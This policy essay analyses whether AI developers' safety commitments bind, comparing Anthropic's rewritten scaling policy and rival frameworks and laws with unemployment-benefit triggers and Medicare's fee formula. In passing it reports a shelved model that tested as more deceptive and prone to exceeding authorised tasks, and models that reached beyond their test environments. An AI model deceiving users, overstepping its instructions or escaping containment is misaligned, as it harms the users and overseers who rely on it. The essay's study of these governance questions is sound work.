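Anthropic's old and new policies both make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, but the default has changed, as Williams and Freund explain. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

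Anthropic's old and new policies differ when the facts are unclear, much as a benefit with an expiry date differs from one that continues until unemployment falls. If nobody could tell whether a rival was close to a dangerous model, or how well the rival would protect such a model, Anthropic could not easily have invoked the old policy's escape clause, so the strong safeguards would have remained in force. Under the new policy, it would lack "clear evidence" of a lead, so its promise to delay would not apply. Such uncertainty is normal because developers keep their unreleased models secret.

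### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic attributed the change partly to the ambiguous biology tests described earlier, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. In 2023, it had expected to need others' help because some later safeguards would be too hard for one developer to implement alone. It had hoped that by the time models were capable enough to require those safeguards, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

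Other developers and several governments took up the idea of safety frameworks. But Anthropic wrote that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

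Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. The ropes were useful only because he couldn't undo them when he changed his mind. A company that sees being unable to undo a commitment as a drawback has a reason to avoid all firm commitments, not just badly designed ones.

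Competition was also a known problem. Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the idea of if-then commitments, had already doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back in a race. He later led the work on version 3.0. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic mainly learned that governments had not made up for the weakness of voluntary promises.

### Safeguards that nobody had worked out

Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, expecting to fill them in as it learned more. It later found that the safeguards it had sketched for those levels might be impossible without help. Its example was SL5, RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. It quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

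RAND's verdict on SL5 doesn't show that the next safeguard Anthropic faced was impossible. Williams and Freund identify the old ASL-4 with SL4, which is one step lower. In version 3.0, Anthropic also recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, even for models that automate AI research.

Anthropic could always have kept its promise under the old policy by stopping, since the policy named not training a model as the alternative when a developer could not protect it. Its case for the change depends on the further claim that stopping while others continued would do more harm than good by letting less careful developers set the pace.

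Anthropic considered filling in ASL-4 and ASL-5 with requirements that would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Leaving the levels blank had made easy requirements a real danger, because a company that defines a safeguard shortly before it is required knows what each definition would require of it, and will be tempted to choose the one it can already meet.

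Extended Benefits (EB) avoids the difficulty because the response is ready before the trigger fires. The law fixes the number of weeks of benefits, and a state agency pays them to people whose claims it already handles. But when Congress changed the pandemic programmes in December 2020, some agencies needed months to start paying the new weeks of benefits. Anyone drafting an if-then commitment should ask whether the developer could carry out the response today and, if not, who will build what is missing and by when. If nobody can answer, the commitment amounts to a promise to pause, and the developer should decide in advance whether it is willing to pause.

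Anthropic's roadmap partly follows this advice. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined by 1 January 2027. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Five weeks later, it announced that it had met the AI research threshold. Better internal testing of this kind is one of the safeguards planned for that threshold.

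This is an encouraging result for a nonbinding goal, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the outcome itself. The goal also covered only the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, while the safeguard for the research threshold covers the protections on its products more generally. Another early success was easier to achieve, since Anthropic had promised only to launch ambitious security research projects, and it had done so by April. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones, because launching a project does not make anything more secure.

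### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky defends the rewrite. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He emphasises how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and argues that some higher standards, including SL5, are out of reach for now. He also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely.

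The word "implied" understates Anthropic's commitment. The company had written explicitly that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which means pausing when the safeguards are missing. But the footnote was public, and people who believed the promise was unconditional had not taken it into account, though Williams and Freund add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

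Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't, and reports that some people now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless.

His summary overstates the change, because the escape clause had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went first. But it also omits that version 3.0 no longer requires a rival to go first. Anthropic can now proceed without invoking an exception if it lacks clear evidence that it is ahead.

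Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not follow.

They also describe the drawbacks of the change. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Releasing a model alongside a report that the risk is unacceptable would attract much less attention. The company would also have damaged its reputation by breaking the old promise, but it can now make the same decision without breaking a promise.

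They suggest other promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. Version 3.0 deserves more criticism for omitting such promises than for dropping a pause that few insiders or close observers expected, because competition doesn't explain the omission.

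### Exceptions for rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, replacing a four-level scale with two thresholds. A model with "high" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. A new clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with such capabilities without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's revised 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do little good unless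 everyone adopts them. The company may decide whether to follow them based on what others do.

| Framework | What can activate the exception | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must be useful in preventing it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must press the US government to act |
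| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Left to the company's judgement |

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding limits. An announcement would let outsiders check the claim about the rival, and the company could not just copy the weakest safeguards on the market. But safeguards could still decline gradually. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and three developers start at nine, eight and four. The leader could cite the weakest and drop to five, and the developer at eight could then do the same. Both would still be more protective than the weakest developer, but the combined score would have fallen from 21 to 14.

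OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not rise should prevent this if the company applies it strictly. However, OpenAI itself judges whether risk would rise, at a time when it would gain from deciding that it would not. Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer still, so an outsider would find it hard to say that the company had broken it.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

At least one developer has held back a model despite competition. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

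OpenAI measured its own model, got an unwelcome result and withheld the model, as an if-then commitment requires. But customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to do the same. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set it back by weeks rather than years. It is also unclear whether a written threshold forced the decision or managers judged the model unfit. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes withhold a finished model, but it is weaker evidence that a rule can make one do so.

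Anthropic then went further. In September its chief executive, Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must "slow the pace" of improvement. At the end of November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of model weights and its alignment work. Lotz reports that he described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

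In February Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause, but it paused anyway in November. The policy permitted this, and in April the company had added a sentence clarifying that it could stop development or deployment even when the RSP did not require it. The delay also came less than three weeks after Anthropic had declared the AI research threshold met, although Lotz did not mention the threshold when explaining his reasons.

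The episode weakens the argument that competition prevents a developer from slowing down alone. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are, but Anthropic accepted it. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

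Nobody can count on a discretionary pause or know when it will end, and the same is true of a benefit extension by Congress. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Outsiders can't tell what level of progress would satisfy the company. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That has the form of an if-then commitment, but its indicator is the company's own opinion.

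Anthropic announced a more precise rule at the same time. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. The company can do this today without anyone's help, and the wait ends automatically. Outsiders would still need a definition of the frontier to know when the wait applies, and two weeks is too short for most of the tests that have given ambiguous results so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", though he acknowledges that the company sometimes accepts some disadvantage to do the right thing.

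### Correction or evasion

An override is more likely to be a correction if new evidence shows that the rule doesn't work as intended, and more likely to be an evasion if only the burden of following it has changed. By that test, most of the rewording of the AI research threshold was corrective. The February text had two possible meanings, and Anthropic had to choose one. The July change narrowed the threshold, which could have helped the company avoid finding that it had been met, but the company declared it met four months later.

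The removal of the entry-level researcher threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic had just written that it could barely measure whether a model had crossed it, which is a good reason to revise an indicator. But under the old policy, Anthropic could have assumed that the model had crossed the threshold and written the affirmative case. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic wanting a more meaningful threshold, but also with it not wanting to declare a crossing.

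The same difficulty arises with the promise to pause. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or act earlier, and do not by themselves justify a weaker response. The argument about competitors could justify one if a lone pause would make the world more dangerous, because then the old rule was defective and removing the pause corrected it. But removing the pause was an evasion if Anthropic would merely have lost money and influence by pausing.

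Nobody has the evidence to settle this. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It was relying on a forecast of how competitors and governments would behave, which also favoured its commercial interests. The delay in November doesn't refute the forecast, because losing six weeks is very different from stopping for as long as it takes to keep out state-backed hackers.

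That difference suggests a pause of limited length, an option missing from the debate in February. EB adds 13 or 20 weeks of support rather than promising it until people find work, so the state knows roughly what it is agreeing to pay. A developer could likewise promise that if a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, it will delay the model by up to three months and publish its reasons if it then goes ahead. Three months may not be enough to build the safeguards, but it would give governments and other developers time to respond, and a company could make that promise without assuming that its rivals will wait.

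A commitment can also limit how its maker revises it. Anthropic explained its February rewrite openly and made it before the higher safety levels applied, which is better than ignoring the policy once they applied. But it named no conditions for restoring the general promise to pause. It could have listed the laws or actions by competitors that would do so. A developer could also agree that any loosened term applies only to models it starts training after the announcement. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders or hold the model back until it could.

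## Deciding what makes the commitment binding

Limits on how a developer may revise its commitment help only if the developer has a reason to respect them. By the time a model crosses the threshold, delay may have become very expensive, and the company may already have gained most of what it hoped to gain by promising. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, and it can arise even when everyone is sincere.

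### A promise worth making but not worth keeping

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott showed that the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out once other people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once there are enough houses, protecting them is worth the money, so the government builds the dams. People who foresee this build on the flood plain despite the announcement.

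In a simplified version of their mathematics, welfare *S* depends on what people do today, *x*, and on tomorrow's policy, *p*. What people do today depends on the policy they expect. A government that could bind itself would choose *p* so that

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The second term is the value of influencing people's behaviour in advance. When tomorrow comes, *x* is in the past, so the government considers only the first term and chooses a different policy. A government that does what seems best at every date can therefore end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule.

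An AI developer might promise that if a model crosses a threshold, it will delay the model for three months while it builds safeguards. Suppose its next model has a 20% chance of crossing. (All the figures here are invented.) If customers, recruits and officials believe the promise, the company gains $200 million now. A delay would cost it $300 million in lost sales and $700 million from customers who switch to a rival, but save it an expected $400 million in accidents and lawsuits, for a net cost of $600 million. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $120 million, so the company comes out $80 million ahead on average if it makes the promise and keeps it.

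Then the model crosses the threshold. The company has already received its $200 million. Waiting will cost it $600 million, while breaking its promise will cost perhaps $250 million in damaged reputation, so it releases the model. Outsiders who foresaw this would not have believed the promise, and the company would not have received the $200 million.

A penalty of more than $350 million would make the company wait if it were sure it would have to pay for breaking its promise. The company should welcome such a penalty, because people would then believe the promise and it would never expect to pay. A $1 million penalty would only raise the cost of breaking the promise from $250 million to $251 million, which wouldn't change the company's decision. Even a $1.5 billion penalty would work only if the company thought it had at least a 23% chance of having to pay.

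A rival's promise can also change the answer, depending on its form. If a rival of the same size has a similar model and both companies wait, no customers switch. Each company loses $300 million in sales but saves $400 million, so it ends up $100 million better off than if both had released. If the rival promises to wait whatever happens, cheating becomes more attractive, because the developer can release its model and take $700 million of the rival's business. It gains $450 million even after the damage to its reputation. But if the rival promises to wait only as long as the developer does, and can respond at once, cheating gains no customers and the developer does better to wait.

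The example leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason for wanting the promise. It also assumes that the company learns only that its model has crossed the threshold, which the promise anticipated. If the company discovered that a delay would not make anyone safer, changing its mind would be ordinary learning, not time inconsistency.

### What gives Extended Benefits its force

EB can pay benefits without a new vote because it is permanent law with its own sources of money. Each state pays its half from its account in the federal Unemployment Trust Fund. The other half comes from a federal account in the same fund. That account receives part of the federal unemployment tax and can borrow from the Treasury when it runs short.

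The same tax keeps states in the programme. Employers owe 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but they normally get a credit of 5.4 percentage points if their state's law meets federal requirements, which include having EB. The credit cuts the tax from $420 to $42 a worker. In a state with five million covered workers, losing it would cost employers about $1.9 billion a year. A state would face this penalty if its legislature dropped EB, but not if it dropped only the optional TUR trigger.

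Claimants also help enforce the law. Someone whose weekly payment stops knows immediately, and federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone denied benefits. People in the same position can also complain to their representatives together. An AI safeguard has no such constituency, because if a developer releases a model it had promised to hold back, the people the delay would have protected may never find out.

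However, no Congress can bind a later one. In 1981 Congress raised EB's thresholds and abolished the national trigger by including the changes in a large budget bill, which Senate rules protected from a filibuster. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, as well as a majority in the House and the President's signature. Lawmakers must also vote in public to take money from people who can tell they are losing it. These obstacles make the rule credible, but they also make its mistakes hard to correct. For example, the lookback is still in the law more than thirty years after the federal Advisory Council criticised it.

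### Public pledges

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds.

That is an if-then commitment, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the text provides no enforcer or penalty. Several signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework and faced no formal consequences. Anthropic also signed. Its 2026 decision to drop its general promise to pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge's sentence about not developing a model at all, but nobody had the job of deciding whether the company had broken the pledge.

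The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a different weakness in that it sets no capability thresholds. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models hacking other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

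Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

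The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance (White House wording, reproduced from Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

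These dates make the accord easier to check than many published frameworks, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then receive no findings for a year.

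The administration can apply pressure in other ways. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants government contracts would take that warning seriously. But the accord doesn't specify what would count as a failure or what the consequences would be, so a company can't judge whether breaking its promise would be worse for it than keeping it.

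### Laws that enforce a developer's own policy

A published safety framework can contain the thresholds and responses that the accord leaves out. By itself, though, it binds the company mainly through the company's concern for its reputation, and the company can rewrite it. California and New York have addressed the reliance on reputation, but companies can still rewrite their frameworks.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow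 from its assessments, and the security of unreleased models.

The law doesn't set capability thresholds or prescribe safeguards. A company could write that it will decide on safeguards case by case, and it would be hard to show that it had broken that policy. But if it promises a particular safeguard at a particular threshold and doesn't provide it, only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can also act against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

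Developers can still change their thresholds, but they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This rule is looser than Anthropic's own policy, which requires publication by the day a revision takes effect. California could make last-minute changes much harder by requiring publication 30 days before they take effect.

Penalties for breaking a policy also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder for the Attorney General to enforce than a precise one. The effect is probably small at $1 million per violation, but it would grow if a legislature raised the fines without setting minimum standards for a framework's content.

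SB 53 may do more through information than through fines. A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't among the listed recipients, so an employee who gives them the same information may lack this protection.

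New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Large developers have been able to register since November, but their duties begin on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Attorney General has already announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

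The final text from the New York State Senate largely copies California's framework requirement, including letting a company change its framework if it explains the change within 30 days, but it is stricter in some places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer also may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

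New York has already shown how easily a legislature can change its own law. The version it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, has no such ban. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Changing the law was relatively easy because nobody depended on it yet, whereas Congress would have to take EB away from people already drawing it.

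New York could also strengthen the law. One bill in the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, which would limit how far a developer could loosen its own. Another would require an outside body to check every year whether each developer had followed its framework. Illinois has also passed a law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

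Congress could pre-empt any of these state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a draft House bill released in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, the draft would have put federal duties on large developers. Whether that made commitments more or less binding would depend on the federal standard.

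### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring a response. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Meta declined to sign, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

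The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, or justify another test of acceptability. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

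The company still decides where its tiers begin, and it can revise them. But it must send the revised framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days and record the reasons for the change. The company can't change the Act's requirements, and the AI Office can challenge a framework that no longer meets them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, enough to change the decision in the earlier example if the company thought a fine was reasonably likely. That likelihood is hard to judge because the power is only four months old and the Commission would have to argue over what "acceptable" means. The Act also constrains models that a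 company uses only internally less than those it releases, and much of the danger from automated AI research could come from internal use.

| Instrument | Required response | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Can the developer change its thresholds? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No development or deployment if risk stays above the company's own threshold | None | Yes | Signed in 2024 |
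| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight, whatever the model's capability | None | It has none | First deadline on 31 December |
| Published frameworks | Whatever the company has written | None of their own | Yes | In use |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follow the company's own framework | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
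| EU code and AI Act | Reduce unacceptable risk or hold the model back | European Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, but the AI Office can challenge the result | In force, with fines since August |

None of these instruments sets a threshold in the law itself that triggers a stated response, as EB's 5% does. A legislature would find it hard to write one because capability tests have become so ambiguous. It could instead require each developer to set a precise threshold and bar the developer from loosening it for models already in training.

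### Commitments that depend on rivals

American states once feared falling behind one another too. A state that taxed employers to fund unemployment benefits risked driving them to states that didn't, and by the end of 1934 only Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law. The Social Security Act then taxed employers everywhere and credited most of the tax back to those in states with their own programmes. A state could no longer save its employers much money by going without a programme, so it could pass a law without trusting its neighbours to do the same. By the middle of 1937 every state had passed one.

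AI developers have no such tax, so some have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay if all its competitors have contained their risks. Such promises reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company. But if two companies each promise to wait once the other does, both can carry on without breaking their promises.

A rule that the commitment takes effect only once enough parties have joined would solve that. Under the National Popular Vote compact, American states agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. The first states to sign risk little, because nothing changes until enough others follow. The six companies in the White House accord could sign a similar agreement to delay models above a common threshold, effective when all six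 had joined. They would first have to agree on the threshold, and would probably need the government's permission, since an agreement between competitors to hold back products could breach antitrust law.

They would also need to detect cheating quickly. In the earlier example, releasing early takes $700 million from the rival over three months, or about $233 million a month. Cheating costs the developer $250 million in reputation and the $100 million it would have gained if both had waited, so cheating is profitable if the rival needs more than about six weeks to notice and respond. Without the damage to its reputation, cheating would be profitable if the rival needed more than 13 days.

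Promises about public releases are fairly easy to monitor because anyone can see a release on the day it happens, but promises about training or internal use are much harder. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, too long to deter cheating in this example, and it relied on access that competitors will never have. Evaluators who already work inside each company could be faster. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a shared commitment without revealing how the other's models work. Both companies would have to permit this and define a crossing the same way.

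Verification between countries is harder still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the scale of AI training (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Inspectors can measure scale more easily than capability, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models unless the parties kept lowering it.

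Even good monitoring will sometimes leave companies unsure whether a rival is cheating. If doubt alone ends the promise, any rumour can release everyone from it. If the promise holds until an evaluator confirms a breach, an honest company may lose customers to a rival while it waits. A limit on how long it must wait would cap that loss.

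## Checking how far the comparison holds

AI developers race one another, unlike the states that run Extended Benefits (EB). Some of the differences between the two fields make the unemployment record a poor guide. The most important is that EB pays benefits to people outside the government, while an AI trigger restrains the company that wrote it.

### Rehearsals and second chances

Seven recessions have begun in the United States since Congress created EB. Economists can test a proposed trigger on all of them, and Congress could revise the levels after seeing them fail. A dangerous AI capability appears for the first time only once. Rivals usually follow within months and may learn from the first crossing, but the first developer can't repeat it with a better threshold. EB's lessons about where to set a level therefore apply less well to AI than its lessons about procedure, which developers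 can practise on harmless models because they finish new ones every few months.

Late action also has different consequences. Congress backdated unemployment benefits after they lapsed, and it has backdated fees for doctors who treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) describes three times in 2010 when Congress missed a deadline to stop a cut in these fees. Medicare may not pay an electronic claim until the 14th day after receiving it, so the first two lapses, of about two days and two weeks, needed no correction. The third lasted until 25 June, and Congress backdated the higher fees to 1 June.

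Nobody can undo an epidemic or recall downloaded model weights. For harms like these, we can't rely on repairing a late trigger afterward, as Congress can with unemployment policy, so the warning against late triggers is stronger. The waiting period for Medicare claims is a more useful precedent because it gave Congress time to act before a missed deadline had any effect. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its research could serve the same purpose if the company used the time to decide whether a threshold applied.

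The evidence that false alarms do little harm doesn't apply to a pause in AI development either. It comes from payments to people who were out of work, and nobody has measured how much harm an unnecessary pause would do.

### Measuring without an agreed definition

The unemployment rate once had no agreed definition. When Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, the government had no regular survey of joblessness. A monthly survey began in 1940, but Congress didn't let the Extended Benefits (EB) program use the unemployment rate from it until 1992.

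AI capability is harder to define because a test can understate or overstate it. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment notes that a model may seem weak only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. It may seem strong because it memorised similar problems during training.

He also describes an experiment that needs no AI model. Novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of making a weapon. Some can message a human expert, who plays the part of a future model, and the others can't. The comparison shows how much good advice helps and at which steps. Researchers can also turn the transcripts into quick tests of whether a model answers as the expert did. Unlike the result of a slow trial of one model, this result wouldn't go out of date whenever a developer released a better model. It could give different developers a common reference point, though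 they would still have to agree on how closely a model may match the expert.

Extended Benefits (EB) uses a numerical threshold that a clerk can apply. Its example is of limited use for AI until if-then commitments have a threshold like that. The case for having someone other than the AI developer do the measuring is stronger than the equivalent case in unemployment insurance, because a vague definition gives the developer more room to interpret the results in its own favour.

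### Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate

Congress has mostly overridden EB to pay people more, so EB's record is a bad guide to what will happen when a trigger imposes a burden. Two other American rules are a better test.

The first is the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), a formula that Congress adopted in 1997 to restrain Medicare's spending on doctors. The formula compared actual spending with a target linked to the growth of the economy. If spending was too high, it reduced doctors' fees in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess. Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8%. No later cut took effect. From 2003 to April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws that overrode the formula for periods of one month to two years. It took five of these laws to cover 2010.

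The postponed cuts accumulated, which made each postponement harder to refuse than the last. The original law limited the change in fees to 7% a year, but from 2006 each override required Medicare to calculate fees, once the override expired, as if it had never existed. Suppose the formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes a $100 fee for four years. In the fifth year the fee drops to $77, a cut of about 23%. The actual cuts due at the start of 2012, 2013 and 2014 were 27.4%, 26.5% and 20.1%.

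Congress finally repealed the formula in an act that President Obama signed on 16 April 2015. A 21% cut had been due on 1 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015). Brookings' *Three Cheers for Logrolling* reports that slower growth in health spending had by then reduced the estimated ten-year cost of repeal from $316 billion in 2012 to $136 billion.

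Congress overrode the SGR's cuts, but it let most other Medicare cuts take effect. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Has Allowed Most Previous Medicare Cuts to Take Effect* examined the savings in four deficit-reduction laws. Virtually all of the savings in the 1990, 1993 and 2005 laws took effect, as did nearly 80% of those in the 1997 law. The SGR accounted for only $12 billion of the $394 billion that the 1997 law was supposed to save over ten years. It turned out to require far deeper cuts than anyone had planned, so overriding it was partly a correction. The overrides still kept doctors' fees from rising as fast as their costs.

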